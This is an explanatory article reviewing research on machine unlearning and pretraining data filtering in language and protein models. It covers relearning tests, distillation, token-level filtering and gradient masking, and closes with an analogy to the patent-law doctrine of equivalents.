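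A model can pass the test and still contain the information. If each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, recovering some may not recover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, because examples of a skill aren't independent. Training on 30% of the addition table teaches a network the other 70% even if it has never added before. For a capability, the tester has to measure how much training it takes to recover it and compare that with how much a model that never had the capability needs to learn it.

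### Methods that aim at removal

*SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues, sorts unlearning methods by whether they are meant to remove a capability or suppress it. It puts gradient ascent and NPO in the removal group, and RMU, refusal training and training on wrong answers in the suppression group. But the survey finds no proof that the methods in the removal group remove anything from a language model, and growing evidence that they only suppress what they target.

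Some of that evidence comes from comparing a model's activations for invented facts it had unlearned, kept, or never seen. After unlearning, the kept and never-seen facts still produced similar activations, while those for the unlearned facts formed a separate group far from both. If the model had lost the unlearned facts, it should have processed them like the never-seen ones. Instead, it still detected them, and this triggered bad answers. Putting an unlearned question next to an ordinary one made the model answer the ordinary one worse too.

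*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* adds that changing a model's weights doesn't prove a capability has been removed, and that a developer who claims removal should also test whether the capability returns after later updates. This matters for hosted models too, because a company could accidentally restore a suppressed capability by continuing to train its own model.

### Replacing an answer with a false one

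A developer can also hide a fact by training the model on false ones. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, call this obfuscation and argue that it adds knowledge rather than removing it. They consider a fact unlearned when the model is as unsure of the answer as one that never trained on it. Obfuscation moves probability to a few false answers, and the model may still pick the true one when a question rules those out.

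One test of obfuscation used Llama 3.1 8B and ten people from Wikipedia. The method trained the model on passages about other people, with the names changed to those of the people to be forgotten. Afterward, when asked where Benedetto Varchi was born, the model answered New York City. But it answered yes to every yes-or-no question about the ten people, regardless of the correct answer. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions with five options fell from 74% to 37%, still above the 20% expected from guessing. For one pair of people, it chose the right answer more often after obfuscation (72%) than before (49%).

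Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. Accuracy fell to 19%, and the model's output for 93% of open questions was that it had no information. When they restricted it to yes or no, it answered yes to 78% of true statements and to between 58% and 75% of false ones, depending on how they chose the false ones. With only 23 true statements, this difference is weak evidence of remaining knowledge.

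The multiple-choice result is less impressive than it looks, because the method trained the model to favor no answer on that kind of question. Sun and colleagues report no relearning test, so the facts could still be in the weights. They also see no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, since a model trained on enough different false answers would favor none of them.

### Shared wording brings facts back

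Forgotten facts can return after further training on text that contains none of them. Researchers call this benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that shared sentence form matters more than shared topic, which had been a common explanation.

They made Llama 2 7B forget ten of TOFU's 200 invented authors and then tried to bring back the authors' full names. One set of further training asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

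similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer text)

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one change, and the longer word has four letters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set about different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the set about the same authors didn't bring back any names, but a few steps of training on the set about different authors did.

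Yoon, Hong and colleagues trace this to the wording of the answers. Nearly all begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning lowered the probability of the repeated words more than that of the names. Further training on the same wording restored the repeated words and, with them, the names.

In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, training on text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of the capability. But the training sets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues trained on each set for the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books.

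As a remedy, they paraphrased the forget set before unlearning, which lowered the similarity from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, the names no longer came back. The model also retained more information about the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. The TOFU experiments used facts from an extra round of training, so the results may not apply to knowledge from the main training. But they suggest that a relearning test can miss hidden knowledge if its training text is worded differently from the forgotten text. Deeb and Roger reduced this risk by using the same question format for training and testing.

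*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how erased capabilities return in networks small enough for researchers to identify which logical rule each neuron had learned. Training on unrelated rules could bring back an erased one, mostly by moving the weights back along the path they had taken during erasure. This is direct evidence that part of an erased capability can remain hidden, though only in tiny networks.

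Newer methods resist recovery better. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that forgotten knowledge didn't return when its models were trained further on the retain set, which is a weaker test than training on the forgotten material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used the stronger test. Models unlearned with its method recovered the knowledge more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a retrained model.

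### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Unlearning methods may leave some of a capability in place because they don't imitate the retrained reference closely enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a network with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and trained a second network on the English alone to serve as a perfect reference. They then trained the bilingual network to match the reference's output probabilities on both languages until the two agreed almost exactly.

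When Lee and colleagues then trained all the networks on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the reference. A new network that started from random weights and had also learned to imitate the reference was about as slow as the reference. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Networks with nearly identical outputs can therefore learn the removed capability at very different speeds, so Sun and colleagues' definition, which compares only how uncertain two models' answers are, can't show that a capability has been removed.

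The new network in that experiment needed a reference that had never trained on Korean, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a suppressed model:

1. The developer suppresses the capability in the original model with an existing method, using a small labelled sample of what to remove and what to keep.
2. The developer creates a new network of the same design with random weights.
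3. The new network trains on ordinary, unlabelled text to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. This is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

The suppressed model still has the capability in its weights, but the new network learns only from the suppressed model's outputs. If those outputs don't show the capability, the new network is unlikely to acquire it by imitating them. In the experiments, the new networks relearned the capability much more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a network trained without the removed material.

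The result of distillation depends on how well the capability was suppressed first. In arithmetic, RMU left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, whereas a method that makes the model's predictions nearly uniform left 80% and 1.3%. The network distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the other model. If a suppressed model still helps with some dangerous requests, a network distilled from it would presumably do so too.

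Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 shrinks to 0.20 and then shifts by 0.06 times a random number. A larger α does more damage, so the removed skill takes longer to relearn, but the repair needs more computation. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a network retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while filtering requires classifying all of it. This computation is in addition to training the original model, but many developers already distil large models into cheaper ones and could add the suppression step before distilling.

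The gain was smaller on more realistic material. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, and tested it with WMDP. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data. This is plausible, but Korean is also much easier to separate from English than dangerous virology is from the rest of biology.

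### How much recovery counts as hidden knowledge

Any network can learn almost anything with enough training, so recovering a capability through retraining doesn't by itself prove that the model was hiding it. Some attacks don't prove it either. *SoK* cites a finding that directly adjusting the numbers that represent a prompt can make a model produce text it never trained on, so an auditor using this method could mistake that text for hidden knowledge.

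Giving the same training to a model that never had the capability helps show whether an unlearned model is recovering it or learning it anew. *UnAct* (2026) made this comparison with image classifiers that had unlearned a class of pictures. After five steps of training that included pictures from the class, accuracy on it was 87.3% for the paper's own unlearning method and 33.6% for SSD, which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set. A network retrained without the class was still at 0.0% after the same five steps, so new learning can't explain the recovery in this case.

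When a capability takes a lot of training to recover, the result is harder to interpret, because some methods try to make further training difficult without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and a more thorough version of their test recovered as much from the RepNoise model as from the original. A developer who reports that a capability is hard to recover therefore has to show that the test was strong enough to find hidden knowledge.

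A model that recovers an unlearned capability through prompting may have worked it out from the prompt instead of remembering it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms and then gave them problems that required those algorithms. There were nine algorithms that none of the three models recovered without hints. With detailed hints, Qwen3-4B models that had unlearned a method for reversing a data-compression step recovered it in 37.5% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for the original model. Leftover memory is unlikely to explain a score so far above the original's, so the models were probably working the method out from the hints.

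The comparison model also needs the same general ability as the unlearned one. A blank network has to learn language before it can learn chemistry, so almost any trained model would learn chemistry faster and seem to have been hiding it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that chess models that had never trained on replies to check could learn them with less than 1% of the data a blank network needed, not counting a short warm-up. A model that never learned a skill can therefore need little data to learn it, and removing a capability completely may only briefly delay someone who has the weights.

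## What models learn when the examples are left out of training

If a developer filters examples out of the data before training, the model never learns them, so its weights can't contain a hidden copy. Most unlearning research uses such a model as its reference, but has to imagine it rather than train it. If the filtered model still has the capability, even perfectly deleting the same examples from a finished model wouldn't remove it.

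What a model learns depends on how much the filter removes, as it did with addition modulo 113. Nobody has a complete table of examples for biology or medicine, so researchers have to choose a filter, train a model on what is left, and test what the model can do.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To build the filter, they started with the 24,453 hazardous papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from most of these papers. The simplest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms. A more selective version sent those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it rated as harmless.

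The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the main stage of training, or about 34.5 million documents. That is 1,400 for every paper on the original list. Many of these documents didn't need to be removed. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

O'Brien and colleagues had to change WMDP's biology questions before using them to measure the result. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also ran a version in which the options are never shown together, and the model's answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both tests. The final stage in the table is the last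 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more science.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Options shown (%) | Options not shown (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
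| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

All the filtered models were close to guessing when they weren't shown the answer options. They did better than guessing when they saw the options, but still clearly worse than the unfiltered model. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the gap, because the unfiltered model and one of the filtered models each gained about two points after extra training on about 99,000 harmless multiple-choice items, and they remained ten points apart.

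These scores also support the suspicion that an unlearning method has removed too much if the model's WMDP score ends up near 25%. Two of the filtered models still scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions, well above Zephyr-7B's score after CUT, though the models differ too much for a close comparison.

The choice among the four filters made little difference. Adding the classifier in the final stage roughly halved the share of documents removed there, from 9.36% to 4.96%, and changed the biology scores by at most about two points. But all four removed far more than the listed papers, so the comparison doesn't show how narrow a filter could be and still keep the knowledge out of the model.

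O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed these false versions into the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions, which is another reason not to treat a few points on this benchmark as evidence of knowledge.

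Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Some models that other researchers trained on data filtered for toxic text were easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because models learn precise scientific facts from a small part of the data, but don't need precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. This hypothesis fits the failure of RMU-like objectives to reduce toxicity.

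### What happened at 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effects of filtering would last by training the filtered models on the hazardous papers. They compared these models with ones protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. The effects of filtering lasted more than ten times longer than those of safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

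O'Brien and colleagues report only that their models resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) instead cites that figure as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. The attack went through its training papers twice, with 16 passages of 2,048 tokens in each step, so it ran out of text after about 9,300 steps. The test doesn't establish that the capability had returned by then, or that it would have stayed away for much longer, so its length shouldn't be quoted as the amount of training needed for recovery.

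The minimum cost of restoring the filtered knowledge through further training is small. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the data would be the main obstacle, and cite the cost of the WMDP project, although that also covered test questions an attacker wouldn't need. They also found that filtered models could answer questions about a passage in the prompt, and that no defence they tried withstood further training combined with such passages.

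### Single words instead of whole documents

Filters that remove whole documents can miss a subject that appears in short passages. GPT-2's training data consisted of English documents, some of which contained a short French phrase, such as a quoted saying. Those phrases were enough for the model to learn some basic French. A filter for French documents would have removed almost nothing, and a filter for every document containing a French phrase would have removed a great deal of English.

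Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue for filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. They tried to remove medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology, the subject closest to it. Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in an educational web collection. A classifier for whole documents marked only 18% as medical, and about half the tokens in those documents weren't medical. Document filtering therefore left some medical text in the collection and removed text that wasn't medical.

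The researchers tried two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but doesn't train on predicting them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on each kind of data.

Their main measure is compute slowdown, which they calculate from the model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token:

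1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them.
2. Train a model on filtered data with compute C and measure its loss on the same medical text.
3. Read off the plot the compute C′ that an unfiltered model needs to reach that loss.

The slowdown is C / C′. For the largest models it was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

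A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model is about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights. A model trained with document filtering is about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights.

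The larger number, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is also less certain. By the same arithmetic, the smallest model in the series, with 61 million weights, used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the plot below the smallest model. The conclusion that token removal did far more damage than document filtering doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Other tests also indicated that the medical knowledge was mostly gone. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed. They still wrote mostly readable English about medicine, but their answers often didn't fit the question. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

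Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by the topics in the exams they later used as tests. Their definition left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, so the filter left text on those subjects in the training data. Someone removing a dangerous capability would have no exam to define what it covers.

### Why a slowdown of 7,000 isn't a recovery cost

Compute slowdown measures how little medicine a model learned in its main training. The amount of further training it needs to catch up depends on how fast it learns medicine from text that contains little else. Rathi and Radford measured this amount separately by training each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many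 as the RMU model, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

So a 7,000-fold slowdown came with only a thirteenfold advantage over an unlearning method that hides what it targets. There are two likely reasons. The filtered model already knows English and biology, which help it learn medicine quickly, much as with the chess models. The loss can also make the model seem to know less than it does. A model never trained to predict medical words gives them all a low probability, and a little training may correct that before the model has learned much medicine.

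With every method, larger models needed fewer tokens, relative to their original training, to recover the capability. This share fell fastest with model size for RMU. Filtering did more damage in larger models, but an attacker could undo it with proportionally less training.

Filtering has to start early, because it was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training. Random errors in the labels also weakened it sharply, and a small rise in the error rate had a large effect when errors were rare. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text. Very large models can then learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but in the experiments removing more text also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

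After training to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This is evidence against the common objection that a model has to know dangerous material to recognise and refuse it. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than recognising toxicity. But it was poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer couldn't easily train it to refuse questions about only some fields. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

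### Facts that the remaining data imply

A filter might have caught the French phrases in GPT-2's data. Filtering is harder when a fact appears nowhere in the data but follows from what does. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained language models only on distances between known cities and one city identified by a code. The models could still identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without any of the distances in the prompt and without writing out their reasoning.

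Experiments with other kinds of hidden fact had similar results. A model trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and a model trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated facts. The hints were also concentrated in a round of extra training instead of being spread through trillions of tokens. The experiments showed that a model can infer a withheld fact, but they didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

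Rathi and Radford cite this work as a reason to worry about loss masking, because a model that receives medical words as context might learn what they mean without training on them directly. Their results are consistent with this concern, since the model trained with masking needed less than a quarter as many tokens to recover as the model trained with removal, even though both filters had marked the same words.

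Inference also limits any classifier that looks for text about a subject. The developer wants to remove the tokens that make the model better at medicine, but the classifier finds tokens that mention medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that it may miss some influential text because that text contains no medical knowledge. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the classifier misses.

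### Nested filters in protein models

Proteins offer a cleaner test of whether a model can work out a missing subject from related ones. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so researchers can define what to remove much more precisely than with web text.

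Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on several versions of one database. Their filters were nested, so each wider filter also removed everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and wider ones removed proteins from all viruses. The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral proteins.

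The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the database and raised the 650-million-weight model's average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, a unit of prediction error. The widest removed 4.8%, or 42 times as many entries, and raised the loss by 0.161 nats. Most of this increase therefore came from a small part of the removed data. Loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. Wider filters had a greater additional effect in larger models.

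When a filter removed only some groups of viral proteins from the training data, the model did worse mainly on those groups and about the same on the rest. It apparently learned each group largely from that group's own examples, as it would have to learn private telephone numbers, rather than from a general rule, as it could learn modular sums. This is encouraging for filtering biological data.

The result was mixed on a harder task, predicting how changes to a protein would affect its function or stability. Between the smallest and largest sizes, predictions for viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins. The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the benefit of size for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins. Extra training on measurements from non-viral proteins also improved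 the largest filtered model's predictions for viral ones, though a sizeable gap remained between it and an unfiltered model with the same extra training. So part of the capability came from the data that the filter kept.

Further training on the removed proteins brought the filtered models back to the level of unfiltered ones on both tasks, for at most about $80 in computing time for the largest model. That excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data, though most protein data are public. The repaired models were slightly worse on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

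Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, which contradicts Rathi and Radford. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more, so the same number of recovery tokens would be a smaller share of the original training. If the dollar cost of recovery keeps rising with model size, filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger protein models, but at $80 it is far from one.

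### Gathering a subject in removable weights

Every filter misses something, and a missed example trains the whole network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit the damage by reserving a few weights for the unwanted subject and setting them to zero after training. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats each example according to its label:

- For an example labelled as unwanted, the model uses all its weights to make a prediction, but training changes only the reserved ones.
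- For an example labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- For an example with no label, the model uses all its weights and training can change any of them.

Once the reserved weights have learned from the labelled examples, they also respond to similar text, so training on an unlabelled example mostly adjusts those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much each group of weights changed. Unlabelled examples could still teach the subject to the rest of the network, but labelling errors matter less because the reserved weights absorb much of what the classifier missed.

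The first test used a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of 2,048 other units for Spanish. They then left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly as soon as a few unlabelled stories got through. With masking, it improved more slowly. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering whenever some of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, but it left the model's English somewhat worse.

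Setting weights to zero can make a model give Spanish words tiny probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model retains its Spanish capability. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the overall probability of each word before measuring the loss.

A second test tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. It compared masking with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a wide one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. For the same loss of other knowledge, masking reduced the model's knowledge of biology more than either filter did, but the model needed 6% more compute to learn general knowledge with masking.

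Filtering out three more subjects made biology only slightly harder for the model to relearn. After the narrow filter, the model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to reach an unfiltered model's loss. After the wide filter, it needed 92 million, or 8% more. Masking also required 92 million, while RMU required 13 million. Masking was therefore no harder to reverse than the wide filter, and its advantages are that it preserves more other knowledge and tolerates missing labels better.

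Another advantage of such methods, Maiwald and colleagues point out, is that one training run can produce two models. The developer can publish the model without the reserved weights and give trusted users the complete one. Wybitul's proposal for access control needed a separable module of this kind. But the models tested so far are tiny. In models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the Spanish leaked into the unreserved weights as size increased, but this trend may not continue in a model a thousand times larger.

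### Training against the subject during pretraining

Filtering only withholds text, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also use some of the removed text to push the model away from the subject. With medicine as the test case, they remove the most medical documents until 20% of the tokens are gone. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. The ordinary steps in between give the model a chance to repair any damage to its other abilities.

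They then trained each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

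At the largest model size, relearning medicine took about twenty times as much training after DETER as after document filtering. For document filtering, the training needed did not grow with model size. Before any further training, the DETER models were also worse at medicine well beyond the documents used for suppression, including on exam questions. Forgetting spread here from a sample of documents to the rest of medicine, perhaps because the network was still forming and had never learned most of the subject. DETER reduced performance in biology more than document filtering alone did, but much less than it reduced performance in medicine. General abilities changed little.

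The amounts are still small, since 2.09 million tokens is around 0.01% of the about 20 billion on which the largest model was originally trained. They also aren't comparable to the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the target was different. An unfiltered model that learned mostly from web pages isn't especially good at predicting the text of medical journals, and a filtered model can probably catch up partly by learning how such papers are written.

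Exam questions are a better measure of how much medicine the models had learned. When Glarou and Jaggi continued training well past the point of recovery in the table, the DETER models still scored lower on medical questions than the models with document filtering, but by the end they scored about the same as those with token filtering. On this measure, actively suppressing medicine therefore had no lasting advantage over removing the medical words more carefully.

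## How patent law tests for equivalence, and whether the test fits a network

Many disputes about unlearning turn on whether two things that differ in detail are the same in substance. A paraphrase differs from the listed sentence but reveals the same fact, and a network can stop answering 1,277 listed sums correctly but still be able to add other numbers. Patent courts have dealt with a similar problem since the 1850s. A patent contains claims, which are sentences defining what nobody else may make, use or sell without permission. A copyist can change one detail and sell a product that no longer fits the wording of the claims but does the same job. Under the doctrine of equivalents, a court can still find that such a product infringes the patent.

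### Manganese in place of magnesium

The modern American version of the doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co.* (1950). Linde owned a patent on a flux for electric welding. The claims described a mixture of calcium fluoride and silicates of alkaline earth metals, a group of elements that includes calcium and magnesium. Linde's own flux contained silicates of both. A rival flux, Lincolnweld 660, used manganese instead of magnesium. Manganese isn't an alkaline earth metal, so the rival flux fell outside the words of the claims. The two products were otherwise alike, and they produced the same kind and quality of weld.

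The Court agreed with the lower courts that the rival flux infringed the patent. In its reasoning, it used two tests that American courts still use. Under the function-way-result test, a substitute is equivalent if it does substantially the same job in substantially the same way with the same result. Under the insubstantial-differences test, it is equivalent if the change is too slight to matter. Chemists had testified that manganese and magnesium react similarly in many ways. Earlier patents had already described manganese silicate in welding fluxes, and there was no evidence that the rival flux came from independent research. The trial judge had also visited laboratories to watch welding demonstrations.

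The Court also warned that two things equal to a third may not be equal to each other. This can happen when equality is tested with a tolerance rather than exactly. Suppose an auditor treats two networks as the same if their accuracy differs by no more than five points. If three networks score 87%, 91% and 95%, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. An auditor who compares each update of a model only with the previous version could therefore approve a series of small changes that together bring back a removed skill.

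Justice Black dissented, joined by Justice Douglas. The researchers behind Linde's patent had experimented with manganese silicate, and several of their original claims covered it, but the courts had held those claims invalid as too broad. The valid claims left manganese out. Black thought manufacturers should be able to rely on a claim's wording without predicting how far a court with little technical knowledge would stretch it. Yoon and colleagues similarly argue for deleting only specified examples, because anyone can check whether a document is on a list.

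### What a patent owner has to prove

By 1997, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Warner-Jenkinson Co. v. Hilton Davis Chemical Co.*, it shared some of Black's concern. The patent covered a way to purify dye by forcing it through a membrane at a pH of about 6.0 to 9.0, and a rival did the same at a pH of 5.0. Each whole step on the pH scale is a tenfold change in acidity, so the rival's liquid was ten times as acidic as the most acidic liquid in the claim. The Court noted that the practical importance of such a difference depends on the context. The size of a numerical gap therefore isn't enough to determine whether two things are equivalent.

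The Court kept the doctrine but required a separate comparison for each element of a claim. A court must decide whether a pH of 5.0 plays the same role as the claimed range, not just whether the two processes are alike overall. It also may not apply equivalence so broadly that it eliminates an element from the claim. The Court added that the rival's intentions are irrelevant and that judges should assess equivalence as of the time of infringement. A substitute that nobody knew about when the patent was issued can therefore qualify as an equivalent.

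Another limit comes from the record of the patent application. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Festo Corporation v. Shoketsu Kinzoku Kogyo Kabushiki Co* (2002) concerned a piston device that moves objects with magnets. While applying for its patents, Festo had narrowed its claims to devices with a pair of one-way sealing rings and, in one patent, a magnetisable sleeve. A competitor then sold a device with a single two-way ring and a sleeve that couldn't be magnetised. The Court held that an applicant who narrows a claim to get a patent is presumed to give up everything between the old wording and the new. The owner can overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the substitute at the time, or that the reason for the change had little to do with the substitute. The Court refused to hold owners strictly to the new wording because words can't describe an invention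 perfectly, even after an amendment.

Equivalence can be hard to prove, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *VLSI Technology LLC v. Intel Corporation* (2023) illustrates. One of VLSI's patents describes a system in which a device, such as a processor, sends a request to a separate controller to change the clock speed. In Intel's chips, a processor core sends a signal about its workload to a power control unit, where one piece of software calculates the new speed and requests it from another. A jury decided that this didn't match the words of the claims but was equivalent to them, and awarded $675 million.

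The appeals court reversed that verdict because VLSI's evidence of equivalence was too weak. VLSI's expert had called the difference a "design choice". According to Leydig's *David Madio Discusses VLSI Technology v. Intel and the Doctrine of Equivalents*, the court replied that it doesn't matter where an engineer could draw a line on a diagram. VLSI had to show that the actual division of work between the devices differed only insubstantially. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Partially Affirms for VLSI on Infringement But Vacates and Remands* (2023) reports that the court requires a patent owner to prove equivalence for each element, show that function, way and result are all substantially the same, and provide specific testimony explaining why the differences are insubstantial.

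General assurances from an expert don't meet this standard. In a 2024 case, the claim required one user action to start a series of troubleshooting steps, but the accused product needed several button presses. Bloomberg Government's *Doctrine of Equivalents Is Strong Patentee Tool, but Needs Care* (2026) reports that the judges called the expert's evidence about the function "because I said so" testimony and his evidence about the way a "word salad".

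### The same result in a different way

According to the *VLSI* judgment, quoted in Klarquist's *Equivalents*, a law firm's digest of cases, the "way" requirement is particularly important in keeping the doctrine within limits. In a 2016 case, two circuits did the same processing in a different order and gave mathematically identical results, but the accused one saved 20 transistors out of a few hundred. The appeals court accepted this as enough evidence for a jury to find that they weren't equivalent. But in a 2015 case, the court upheld a finding of equivalence even though the patented method of preparing a drug solution dissolved the drug before removing the oxygen, while the rival method removed the oxygen first. So neither identical outputs nor a different order of steps is enough on its own to decide equivalence.

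Bloomberg Government reports a case in which the accused drug was bioequivalent to the patented one, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient from both to about the same extent and at about the same rate. The court held that bioequivalence didn't satisfy either test for equivalence. A model's score on a set of questions is similar evidence, because it measures the result but not the way the model produces it.

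The doctrine can also work against a patent owner. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1950 that a product may fit the literal words of a claim but be so changed in principle that it does the job in a substantially different way. A court can then narrow the claim and find that the product does not infringe. Lawyers call this the reverse doctrine of equivalents and trace it to an 1898 judgment about railway brakes. Its status is uncertain. Dennis Crouch reports on the patent law blog Patently-O that the Federal Circuit considered it in *Steuben Foods* in January 2025 but did not decide whether it survived the Patent Act of 1952.

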